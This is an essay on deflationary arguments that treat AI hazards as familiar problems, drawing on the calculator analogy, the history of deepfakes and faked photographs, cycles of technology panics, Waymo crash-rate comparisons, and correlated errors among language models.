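# Deflationary arguments about AI: treating advanced AI as a familiar historical problem

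## What a deflationary argument is

A deflationary argument about artificial intelligence (AI) redescribes a hazard attributed to the technology as an updated version of an older problem and concludes that ordinary concern is enough. The comparison of chatbots with pocket calculators is a familiar example. Gideon Lewis-Kraus called explanations of this sort "deflationary" in a late 2023 New Yorker essay. He was writing about *The Handover*, in which the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman presents states and corporations as artificial agents that people built long before computers. A Hay Festival announcement called them "immensely powerful robots". Blake Smith, who reviewed the book for Literary Review, thought this history made AI look less radically new, if not less terrifying.

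To console anyone, an explanation has to do more than make AI look old. Lewis-Kraus distinguished two modes of consolation. The argument from precedent holds that we met this hazard before and coped, so we will probably cope again. The argument from human error holds that the machine's faults are ones people already have. Both assume that history is continuous. A record of coping is a guide to the future only where the future resembles the past in whatever made coping possible. The argument from human error depends on continuity less obviously, because it relies on checks such as audits and second opinions, which exist because people make mistakes. These checks will catch a machine's mistakes only to the extent that machines go wrong in similar ways, and no faster than people can check.

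### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone names a new hazard.
2. The speaker matches it to an older one.
3. The speaker carries over the record of how people coped with the older hazard.
4. The speaker judges ordinary concern sufficient.

Few speakers spell all of this out. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, came close in January 2023, when school districts in New York, Los Angeles and Seattle had just banned his company's chatbot, ChatGPT. The hazard was that pupils would have it do their homework. "We adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class," Altman said in an interview quoted by Gizmodo. That sentence contains both the match and the record, and he concluded that everyone needs to adapt to generative text. He conceded that this was "a more extreme version" of the calculator story. In May 2024, according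 to Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), he added search engines to the list of past alarms, dismissed the reaction to calculators as overblown and described ChatGPT as "a calculator for words". He drew the parallel with search engines again in February 2026, recalling teachers' fear that instant access to information would undermine education (Business Today, 2026).

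Scholars make the argument too. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) argues against using software to identify machine-written text, partly by comparison with the calculator, since nobody would run an algorithm over a pupil's answers to find out whether the pupil had used one. It describes generative AI as "more disruptive, but not conceptually different". The paper also shows that treating a technology as a familiar problem can still involve a good deal of work. Schools held some tests in person without calculators, went on teaching multiplication by hand in primary school, and set other exercises that a calculator could not solve or that required pupils to use one well. The paper recommends sorting learning objectives in a similar way for language models. Treating AI as a familiar problem rules out only measures that had no counterpart in the older case.

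Most of the disagreement is about whether AI matches the earlier case and whether the historical record carries over to it. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a study of university mathematics teaching, accepts the history of the calculator that Altman relies on. Mental arithmetic suffered, but the feared general collapse of competence did not follow, and schools reorganised the teaching of numeracy around number sense. Osano attributes this outcome to two conditions. Pupils learned the basic skills before they handed them over, and the calculator did only mechanical computation. It could not formulate a model or construct a proof, so students still had to learn everything beyond computation. Generative AI offers plausible output for all of this work, and it makes fluent errors that a novice cannot detect. Osano concludes only that the history of the calculator cannot settle whether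 students will lose their competence. Whether they can safely delegate work depends on whether they learned the basics first and can check the result.

A defender of the comparison can answer that supervised examinations will now provide the protection that the calculator's own limits once provided. This may well be right, but it needs evidence about examinations. The fact that schools once coped with calculators no longer provides much support.

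Grander comparisons, such as those of generative AI to the printing press, steam power or electricity, have the same problem. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that such analogies seldom specify which shared property they rely on. With the printing press it might be the scale on which texts circulate, the disruption of established authorities on knowledge, or the speed of cultural change, and each suggests a different lesson. They also distinguish structural consequences, which follow from a technology's mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Printing made thousands of identical copies possible wherever anyone set up a press, but it contributed to the break-up of the Catholic Church only in combination with vernacular translations and the protection of local princes.

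Coping looks like a contingent consequence in this sense. It was teachers, not the calculator itself, who reorganised mathematics teaching, under particular conditions and with enough time. If coping is contingent, a record of it describes what certain institutions managed to do, and it applies to a new case to the extent that the case has comparable institutions and conditions.

Comparing a new hazard to old ones means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how the new one will go. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) uses the class of technologies that people expected to weaken the mind, including the printing press, the telephone and the internet. It argues that because those predictions kept failing, one should start with a lower estimate of the probability that the next such prediction is true. It cautions that agentic AI (systems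 that carry out tasks with some independence) may not belong in this class, because it can substitute for reasoning itself, whereas earlier tools stored or transmitted the products of reasoning. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, places AI in three classes at once, alongside nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the successive waves of computing since the 1970s. These classes lead to very different expectations about the same technology.

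### Three continuities

"History is continuous" is too loose a premise to test. It combines at least three claims, which can come apart:

- Continuity of kind: the new hazard works by the same causes as the old one.
- Continuity of pace: change arrives no faster, relative to our ability to respond, than it did before.
- Continuity of correction: mistakes remain visible, survivable and repairable, so that trial and error still works.

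A discontinuity is a failure of at least one of them. A sudden jump on a technical measure, such as a test score that doubles between two versions of a system, is not itself a discontinuity. It may lead to one, or it may change very little outside the laboratory.

Computer software shows how continuity of kind can fail while continuity of correction holds. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2001) describes how lawyers first struggled to decide who could own a program. Nothing like software had existed before, and an owner could give away any number of copies and still have the original. A program might be the expression of an idea, which copyright would cover, a process for changing a machine's internal state, or a series of mental steps that nobody ought to own. Policy makers chose copyright and later extended patent law to some types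 of software. The choice may have been poor, but people could see its effects, live with them and amend the rules.

Johnson would put the novelty more cautiously. She calls the ethical issues around computers "new species of traditional moral issues." The genus, in this case property, is old, but the species has features that keep people from applying the old rules mechanically. Her account points to a difficulty in judging continuity of kind, because the answer depends on the level of description. Almost any hazard is old if described broadly enough (as deceit, theft or loss of skill) and new if described narrowly enough. This is why the continuity is defined by causes, that is, by whether the mechanisms that made the old hazard dangerous and the old remedy effective are still at work. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) applies a similar test to a profession.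 On its account, earlier technologies mostly affected how people communicated and disseminated results, and had much less effect on how they created them. A tool that takes part in the creation would differ in kind even if it spread slowly.

A new problem can be of the same kind as an old one and still arrive too fast for people to respond in time. A school might recognise a chatbot-written essay as the old offence of handing in somebody else's work, and still have no workable rules in place before its pupils sit their examinations. Makrehchi's history of computing raises the same issue on a larger scale. It treats AI as the fourth wave in a series, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, with each wave automating a little more and reaching a wider public. By Makrehchi's figures, personal computers took nearly two decades to reach about a tenth of the world's population,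 while generative AI reached hundreds of millions of users within one or two years. Fast adoption alone does not show that AI breaks the pattern, since society may also have become quicker to respond. Under the test Makrehchi therefore proposes, continuity prevails if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and a discontinuity becomes more likely if change overwhelms them within months.

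Correction can also fail when change comes at an ordinary pace. Suppose a university brings AI into its mathematics courses over a decade, through its usual committees. If its students never learn enough to recognise a fluent but false derivation, nobody in the classroom will notice or repair the error. In Osano's pessimistic scenario, the university keeps certifying a competence that its graduates no longer have. Other mistakes are easy to see but impossible to undo. Makrehchi calls these "one-way doors" and gives as examples runaway automation and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Both problems bear on the most general reassurance in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, that past upheavals "eventually became governable". "Eventually" allows for a long period of error, which societies can tolerate only while continuity of correction holds.

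### "It works, and it is familiar"

Someone making a deflationary argument accepts that the technology works, unlike someone who claims that AI is mere hype or that the feared system will never exist. Robert Skidelsky made the second kind of claim in *The Machine Age*. According to The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023), he dismissed the possibility of annihilation by a superintelligent computer because "science tells us that we cannot create such a being". If he is right, there is no hazard to compare with an older one. Altman, by contrast, accepts that ChatGPT can write the essay, which is why he compares it to a calculator. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also assume that AI is useful when they call it a "normal technology" whose effects will unfold like those of electricity and other technologies used across most of the economy.

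Scepticism about what AI can do and the deflationary argument depend on different evidence. When a system does something a sceptic had declared impossible, that counts against the sceptic but not against the deflationary argument, which compares AI to technologies that worked, such as electricity. Weakening the deflationary argument would take evidence that the causes differ from those of the older case, that institutions are falling behind, or that people cannot see or repair the mistakes. A commercial failure would encourage the sceptic, but it would not show whether the hazards of a working system are familiar.

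People also tend to deflate AI's achievements. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* describes how people considered chess a good measure of intelligence, then largely abandoned it when chess engines beat the masters by mechanically exploring possible moves. Researchers call this the "AI effect". It concerns what counts as intelligence, not how dangerous a system is, and an unintelligent system can be just as hazardous.

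### The larger hazards

The dispute is heated because it involves hazards far more serious than homework. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The alignment problem is the problem of getting an artificial agent to pursue what people want. Those who are most alarmed fear that failing to solve it could end in catastrophe, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expresses this fear.

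Each deflationary argument concerns a particular hazard, so a person can accept some and reject others. Altman, for example, compares ChatGPT to a calculator but has also called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a remark that advocates of the international agreement quote in their support. The two views can be consistent, because the record of how schools coped with calculators might be a good guide to homework but not to superintelligence.

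In late 2026 the choice of comparison has practical consequences, because AI systems increasingly act for their users as well as answer questions, and governments, schools and firms are still working out the rules. They tend to draw their remedies from the comparison they accept. Makrehchi's nuclear parallel leads to containment, independent audits and export controls, while the industrial parallel leads to retraining and competition policy. Qadri and colleagues warn that an imprecise analogy directs such measures at the wrong property of the system. They add that generative AI's current defaults, such as answers without a traceable source, are still choices, and that large technical systems become harder to change over time, until people stop noticing the assumptions built into them.

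## The argument from precedent: deepfakes, faked photographs and past panics

Deepfakes allow an argument from precedent to be checked against events, because the alarm, the historical reply to it and several years of experience are all on record. A deepfake program learns the features of a person's face or voice from many real recordings and imposes them on a recording of someone else. The name comes from a Reddit user who gave away software for making them. Many early examples put actresses' faces into pornographic films, and an article by the technology writer Samantha Cole brought them to wide attention in December 2017. The worry soon spread to politics and then to evidence in general. In 2018 Franklin Foer wrote, "We're not so far from the collapse of reality", in a passage quoted in Psyche's *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*.

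### Recordings as a backstop

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) makes a careful philosophical case for alarm about deepfakes. People learn much of what they know about public events from others' testimony, which they can reasonably rely on because known liars and fools lose standing. Recordings correct false testimony after the event, as when a tape from June 1972 showed that Richard Nixon's denials about Watergate were false. They also discourage false testimony in the first place, because anyone describing a public event knows that someone may have recorded it. Rini considers this second function more important, and calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony.

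A recording can serve as a backstop for testimony only if it has authority of its own. Someone who learns a fact from a painting has to trust the painter's skill and honesty, much as a listener trusts a speaker. Looking at a photograph is closer to seeing the thing itself. Rini fears that deepfakes will make recordings no more authoritative than paintings through a series of "backstop crises". In such a crisis, a damaging tape of a politician appears, the politician calls it a deepfake, experts contradict one another on television, and the public divides along party lines. After several of these episodes, nobody treats a recording as conclusive, and speakers have less reason to be truthful.

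Deepfakes can do harm even if no fake video fools anyone. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage guilty people gain when they can dismiss real footage as fake. Doubt about a real video can do damage in other ways too. In late 2018, opponents of Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, claimed that a video of him was a deepfake. It was probably genuine, but according to Rini the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

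Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, treats the same danger as a matter of quantity. Video has been informative partly because it was hard to fake. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he had warned that easily made fakes could leave it with no more value as evidence than a drawing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a real bribe leaves video evidence half the time, and someone fakes a video for one in every 10,000 bribes that never took place. Seeing a video then multiplies the odds that the bribe happened by 5,000. If fakes become so common that one in ten of the imaginary bribes has a video, seeing one multiplies the odds by only five. Video still works as evidence in the same way, but it has gone from nearly conclusive to weak.

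### The reply from photographic history

In November 2023 the historian Daniel Immerwahr, drawing on the computer scientist Walter Scheirer, argued in The New Yorker that deepfakes had done little of the predicted damage to politics. *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)*, the magazine's podcast episode about his essay, attributes this partly to people's good instincts for spotting deception. Immerwahr also thinks that politics depends more on emotion than on evidence, so people do not need a convincing video to go on believing what they already believe.

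Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, develops the historical reply more fully and makes three claims:

- Deepfakes look much less alarming once one recognises how far trust in recordings depends on social norms.
- The history of photographic manipulation contains important precedents for them.
- Proposed remedies have concentrated too heavily on technology, such as detection software.

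Habgood-Coote makes the claim about norms against Rini, denying that viewers ever relied on the camera alone. Just as someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed and maintain it, someone who believes a news photograph depends on a trade that punishes its members for altering pictures. A deceptive deepfake breaks the rules of such a practice, but people already break them by editing interviews misleadingly, changing the speed of a video or presenting footage out of context, and viewers still learn a good deal from video. On this view, deepfakes make a partly reliable practice less reliable but don't change the kind of knowledge viewers get from it.

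His precedents go back almost to the invention of photography. Early photographers had trouble capturing a landscape without overexposing the sky, so many added a sky from a separate negative, sometimes using the same one for several pictures. William Mumler published multiple exposures as photographs of spirits. After his trial in 1869, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The newspaper feared for private reputations and for "the historian of future times".

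Eugène Appert's pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune of 1871 come closer to a political deepfake. He photographed the streets, photographed posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and painted over the result. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, film-makers staged cavalry charges and used toy boats for naval battles. In the 1920s the New York Evening Graphic became notorious for its "composographs", collages that illustrated current scandals and often included sexualised pictures of women.

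The editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'". Habgood-Coote relies here on the historian Andie Tucher, who traces the later decline of the practice to a change in professional standards. In the 1880s journalists used "fake" as a neutral word for inventing details that gave a story colour. By the late 1890s they defined themselves by their commitment to facts, and the word had become an insult. Newspaper photographers had the same argument and adopted a similar standard. In Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a shorter version of his case, Habgood-Coote suggests attaching some of the same disgrace to highly realistic deepfakes.

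This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks deepfakes have no precedent. It is a weaker reason for calm, and Habgood-Coote does not offer it as one. He says he is not really arguing that deepfakes are no problem, and he sees grounds for pessimism about the social practices around them. His best historical model of a world full of fakes is the American illustrated press of the 1880s and 1890s, where photographers responded by debating their standards. That is evidence about photographers, not about whether readers went on trusting the pictures in the meantime. The new standard also formed within a trade whose members had a professional reputation to protect, whereas someone who posts deepfakes anonymously has no such reputation at stake.

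Rini had anticipated the comparison with photographs and gave four reasons to doubt it. Moving pictures with sound grip people more than stills do. A faker with the right software can quickly supply a second recording when somebody challenges the first. Mass production allows hostile governments to flood the public with contradictory videos until people stop believing any source. Her last reason, perhaps the most important, is that photographs survived the editing program Photoshop when people who doubted them could turn to video, a more trustworthy medium. People who doubt a video have no such fallback. Osano made a similar point about the calculator, which schools had coped with under a condition that the newer technology removes.

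Habgood-Coote's partial answer is that different sources of testimony might check one another, without any of them serving as the foundation. People may have managed this way before recordings existed. Rini replies that nobody alive in the rich countries has lived in a world without recordings, so even if the old habits would work, relearning them would be hard.

### What happened at the elections

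The 2024 elections tested the political part of the alarm. That December, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who hold the "normal technology" view, published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took every case from WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world. They sorted the cases by whether anyone intended to deceive, and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

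They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Of the 22 uses in campaigning, 19 were apparently meant to improve the material, for example by translating a speech. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. A video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar to the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars at most.

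Cruder methods were also far more common. The News Literacy Project, which documented falsehoods about the American election, found "cheap fakes" (such as slowed-down or selectively cut video) seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute these results to the demand for misinformation. People accept false claims that suit their existing views, so a fake does not need to be sophisticated. Additional fakes also compete for the attention of the same partisans.

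*Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) argued that the technology was poorly suited to producing believable political misinformation. An expert quoted in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* said that AI did not drive two of the major false stories of the campaign's last weeks, one about people eating pets and the other about federal hurricane relief. The New Atlantis compares two fakes from the war in Ukraine. A staged bombing took a week to disprove, by which time Russia had invaded, but people exposed a deepfake of President Zelensky within minutes.

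The study is good evidence that AI fakes had much less effect on the 2024 elections than many people had feared. Like any collection of known cases, however, its database would miss a fake good enough to escape notice. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, and mention a German Marshall Fund list with 133 entries, though that list covers a longer period. They also had to judge other people's intentions and estimate the costs themselves.

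Rini's main fear was not deception, so a count of deceptive fakes does not address it. Testing her argument would require evidence on whether politicians escape blame by disowning real recordings and whether witnesses become less careful. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves include the first of these effects, the liar's dividend, among the real dangers of synthetic media. Rini was writing in 2020 about effects perhaps five or ten years away, so the period her forecast covers is not yet over.

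*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the calm. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators make AI's role obvious, or use AI for promotion, to limit their legal and reputational risks. It contrasts this finding with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, including earlier ones by Kapoor and Narayanan. Better tools will change little if the main constraint is the public's limited appetite for falsehood, but if it is fear of the consequences, it holds only where somebody can identify and punish the maker. In January 2024 a robocall in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the stunt.

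### Sexual images, fraud and the price of a fake

Pornography was the main use of deepfakes from the start. Rini cites the security firm Deeptrace, which tracked 15,000 deepfakes on the web in summer 2019, nearly double the number from earlier that year. Of the 15,000, 96 per cent were pornographic. Five years later Kapoor and Narayanan, who were sceptical of the political alarm, listed non-consensual images and child sexual abuse material first among the real dangers, though they gave no figures for either.

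Sexual deepfakes can do harm without fooling anyone. In January 2018 a Reddit user asked for one of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, and explained, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done". The debate about trust in evidence rarely covered this kind of abuse. The composographs are a precedent for it from the history of photography, but not a reassuring one, because the Graphic was still printing them in the 1930s, decades after journalists had made "faker" an insult.

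Fraud is harder to judge. The WIRED database contained four scams that used deepfakes of politicians, too few to establish a trend. Kapoor and Narayanan set these aside as a separate problem for which other tools exist, such as online platforms removing scam networks. They also concede that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. Sophistication matters less for political misinformation, because its audience is already willing to believe it.

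Price helps explain why the same technology mattered so little in elections and may matter so much elsewhere. The magician who made the fake Biden recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. A human impersonator would have been affordable too. Anyone hoping to sway an election still has to reach a large audience and risk prosecution, so saving a few hundred dollars on the recording hardly affects the decision to try.

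The saving matters much more when the target is a private person. Suppose one attempted swindle in a thousand brings in $5,000, so an attempt is worth $5 on average. Spending $200 on a fake for each attempt would lose money, but at $1 each it is profitable to try thousands of people. A sexual image of a classmate also doesn't need a mass audience to cause harm. Few pupils would have hired a photo retoucher to make one, and a free program removes the need to.

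The technique in these cases is much like Appert's, but a lower price lets more people use it and afford a wider range of targets. The problem can therefore stay the same in kind while cases become more frequent, and a police force that could deal with one a year may be unable to deal with one a week. Habgood-Coote may be right that deepfakes bring only a quantitative change, but such a change can be large enough to overwhelm institutions that coped before.

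### The cycle of technology panics

A more general version of the argument is that people panic about every new medium and the panic passes. Orben (2020) describes this pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. She opens with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Americans owned about 44 million radios by then, up from 6,000 in 1922. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays, but the same questions about addiction came back with comic books, television, video games and social media.

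The cycle has four stages:

1. *Panic creation.* A technology spreads, and people assume that it affects everyone in the same way and that society can do little to steer it. They link it to an existing trouble, as Americans linked comic books to juvenile delinquency in the 1950s.
2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians take up the cause, which can spare them harder subjects such as inequality, and leave scientists to find the answers.
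3. *Wheel reinvention.* The scientists have no theory to carry over from the previous technology. They begin again by asking whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which children and which content.
4. *No progress, new panic.* Research moves too slowly to guide policy. Another technology becomes popular and the process restarts.

Orben finds that evidence did not settle the concern in any of these cases. People moved on to the next technology. This matters for the argument from precedent because an alarm that fades in this way may have been false, or it may have been sound and people may have grown used to the damage. An American task force, for example, concluded that violence on television was a major contributory factor in violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Smiley (2022), who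 draws on Orben's work, goes further and describes fears about new technologies as "rarely becoming a reality", which the existence of a cycle does not establish.

Orben does not suggest that society can relax. She cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, it is so entrenched that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. If people learn so little from each panic, they will be poorly prepared for a technology that does serious harm.

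In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the pattern to AI. In an essay published by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he argued that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet". Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reports that he wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him saying that a moral panic is "by its very nature irrational", because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria. But Andreessen also said that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that the existence of a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about (bakingpixel, *a16z*, 2023).

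This qualification removes most of the reassurance. If every important technology sets off a panic, whether or not it is harmful, then a panic is not evidence for or against harm. Andreessen's list includes the automobile, which did not destroy society but has killed a great many people. Inferring that the alarm about AI is probably false requires knowing how often such alarms have been false.

### What a list of false alarms leaves out

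Andreessen takes his history from Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past panics about technology. Such a collection cannot show how often warnings prove true. Suppose that newspapers once printed 100 warnings about new technologies, of which 70 proved false and 30 true. Someone collecting panics will mostly pick from the 70, because a warning that came true no longer looks like a panic. Readers of the collection will see warnings fail almost every time, although three in ten were right. Some of the failures may also be warnings that people heeded in time, which also complicates the records of atomic weapons and genetic engineering. Someone who collects only vindicated warnings will have the opposite bias and conclude that alarm is usually justified.

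Part of the alarm about deepfakes proved right. Habgood-Coote lists Cole's article of December 2017 among those in which the apocalyptic story took shape. Its headline said, in stronger language, that AI-assisted fake pornography had arrived and that everyone was in trouble. "Everyone" was an exaggeration, but Deeptrace's count confirmed the warning about pornography less than two years later. Anyone who treats the whole alarm as a single prediction that trust in evidence would collapse will judge it false and overlook the warning that was correct.

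Some older alarms also look better founded when their claims are examined one by one. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an American bill of 1912 as an early instance of the recurring fear of faked pictures. The bill, which died in the Senate, would have made editing photographs without the subject's consent a crime. Makers of sexual deepfakes fail to obtain that same consent. The New York World's fear for future historians also had some basis. Habgood-Coote notes that in the 1930s a historian mistook Appert's montages of the Commune for real photographs of staged events.

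## The argument from human error

Lewis-Kraus's other way of reassuring readers relies on human weakness rather than past success. In *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* he calls it the "Since when were we so great?" approach. The argument is that human memory invents facts as ChatGPT does, eyewitnesses often pick out the wrong suspect as face-recognition software does, and human drivers crash as driverless cars do.

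The argument rightly compares a machine's error rate with that of whoever would otherwise do the job, since the machine's rate means little on its own. If, to take invented numbers, a program wrongly identifies one suspect in 50 and witnesses wrongly identify one in five, a police force that relies on witnesses until the program is perfect will meanwhile accuse ten times as many innocent people as it would using the program now. The comparison is fair only if the machine and the person face the same cases and their errors are counted in the same way. Driving comes close to meeting these conditions, because the police have long recorded human crashes and one company's cars have now covered hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

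### Driverless cars and human drivers

A crude version of the argument infers, from the fact that driver error is the final failure in more than nine out of ten crashes, that a car without a driver would avoid nearly all of them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, examined this inference in 2020. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* attributes only about a third of these crashes to mistakes that a car would avoid simply by perceiving more accurately than people and never becoming incapacitated. Preventing the rest would depend on how the car's designers programmed it to drive, so the size of the benefit has to be measured.

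The best measurements concern Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used county crash records and detailed traffic counts to estimate how often people crash at particular places and times. By that measure, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had on the same mix of places, days and hours, according to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*.

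Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates are two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times the average at weekends. People do only about 1.5 per cent of their driving in those hours, while Waymo's share is roughly four times as large, so a comparison with the all-day human average would have held Waymo to too strict a standard. Of the 359 avoided crashes, 189 fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when many human drivers are tired or drunk.

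The advantage also varies by type of crash. An earlier paper in the same journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven groups. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page that the company updates with a similar method, shows the same pattern over 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Its figures for crashes with a reported injury include the following:

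| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Overall, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Rear-end collisions fell least, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

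Waymo conducted these studies itself, so an outside check is valuable. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the IIHS read the official description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

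Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences in reporting. People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Companies are more likely to report every crash that qualifies, and until a rule change in 2025 they also had to log trivial incidents. Waymo adjusts the human injury figures for underreporting with a national estimate that may not fit each city. Even without this adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate.

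The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Fatal crashes are too rare for a direct comparison, even at Waymo's mileage, and the human rate varies by place. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

The results also cover only one company. Other operators must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation and test-track results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system. It crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. The claim that driverless cars are safer than people can therefore be made only about particular systems on particular roads.

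Critics also object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that this average includes bad and drunk drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a stricter comparison based on insurance claims. The study covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for people in new cars with modern driver-assistance equipment. Comparing Waymo with better-equipped cars therefore hardly narrows the gap, though this comparison does not isolate sober and careful drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) would compare driverless cars with public transport instead, since drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. It also lists failures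 that crash statistics omit, such as driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles.

Even with these limits, Waymo's record strongly supports the argument from human error. For someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary driver in Phoenix, the average crash rate is close to what they need to know.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

An average error rate is less useful when one decision is supposed to catch the errors of another. Suppose two doctors each miss 5 per cent of cancers, and the cases they miss are unrelated. Together they will miss only 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent, of cancers in patients who see both. If two clinics instead use the same diagnostic system, which misses only 3 per cent of cancers but always the same ones, the second clinic will repeat every miss by the first. Together they will still miss 3 per cent, twelve times as many as the two doctors.

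Among 10,000 patients with cancer, each doctor would miss 500, but only 25 would be missed by both. The system would miss 300 at the first clinic and the same 300 at the second. Its lower average error rate makes it the better choice for anyone who will see only one clinic, but the average doesn't show that it is much worse for anyone who relies on a second opinion.

The example overstates the benefit of a second doctor because it assumes that the two doctors' errors are independent. Some tumours are hard for anyone to see, so doctors trained in the same way will often miss the same ones. If the second doctor misses 60 per cent of the cancers that the first one missed, the pair misses 3 per cent in total and no longer has an advantage. Two different diagnostic systems might also share only some of their errors. The value of a second opinion, from a person or a machine, depends on how much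 the errors overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured part of this overlap for language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same answer on the questions that both got wrong. This restriction matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

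When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offered ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A user who buys a second model from another company may therefore get less independence than expected, particularly if both models are among the most accurate.

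These figures describe what the user sees when two models both fail, not how often that happens, which is the number the clinic example requires. Identical wrong answers look like confirmation, whereas different ones would warn the user that something is wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

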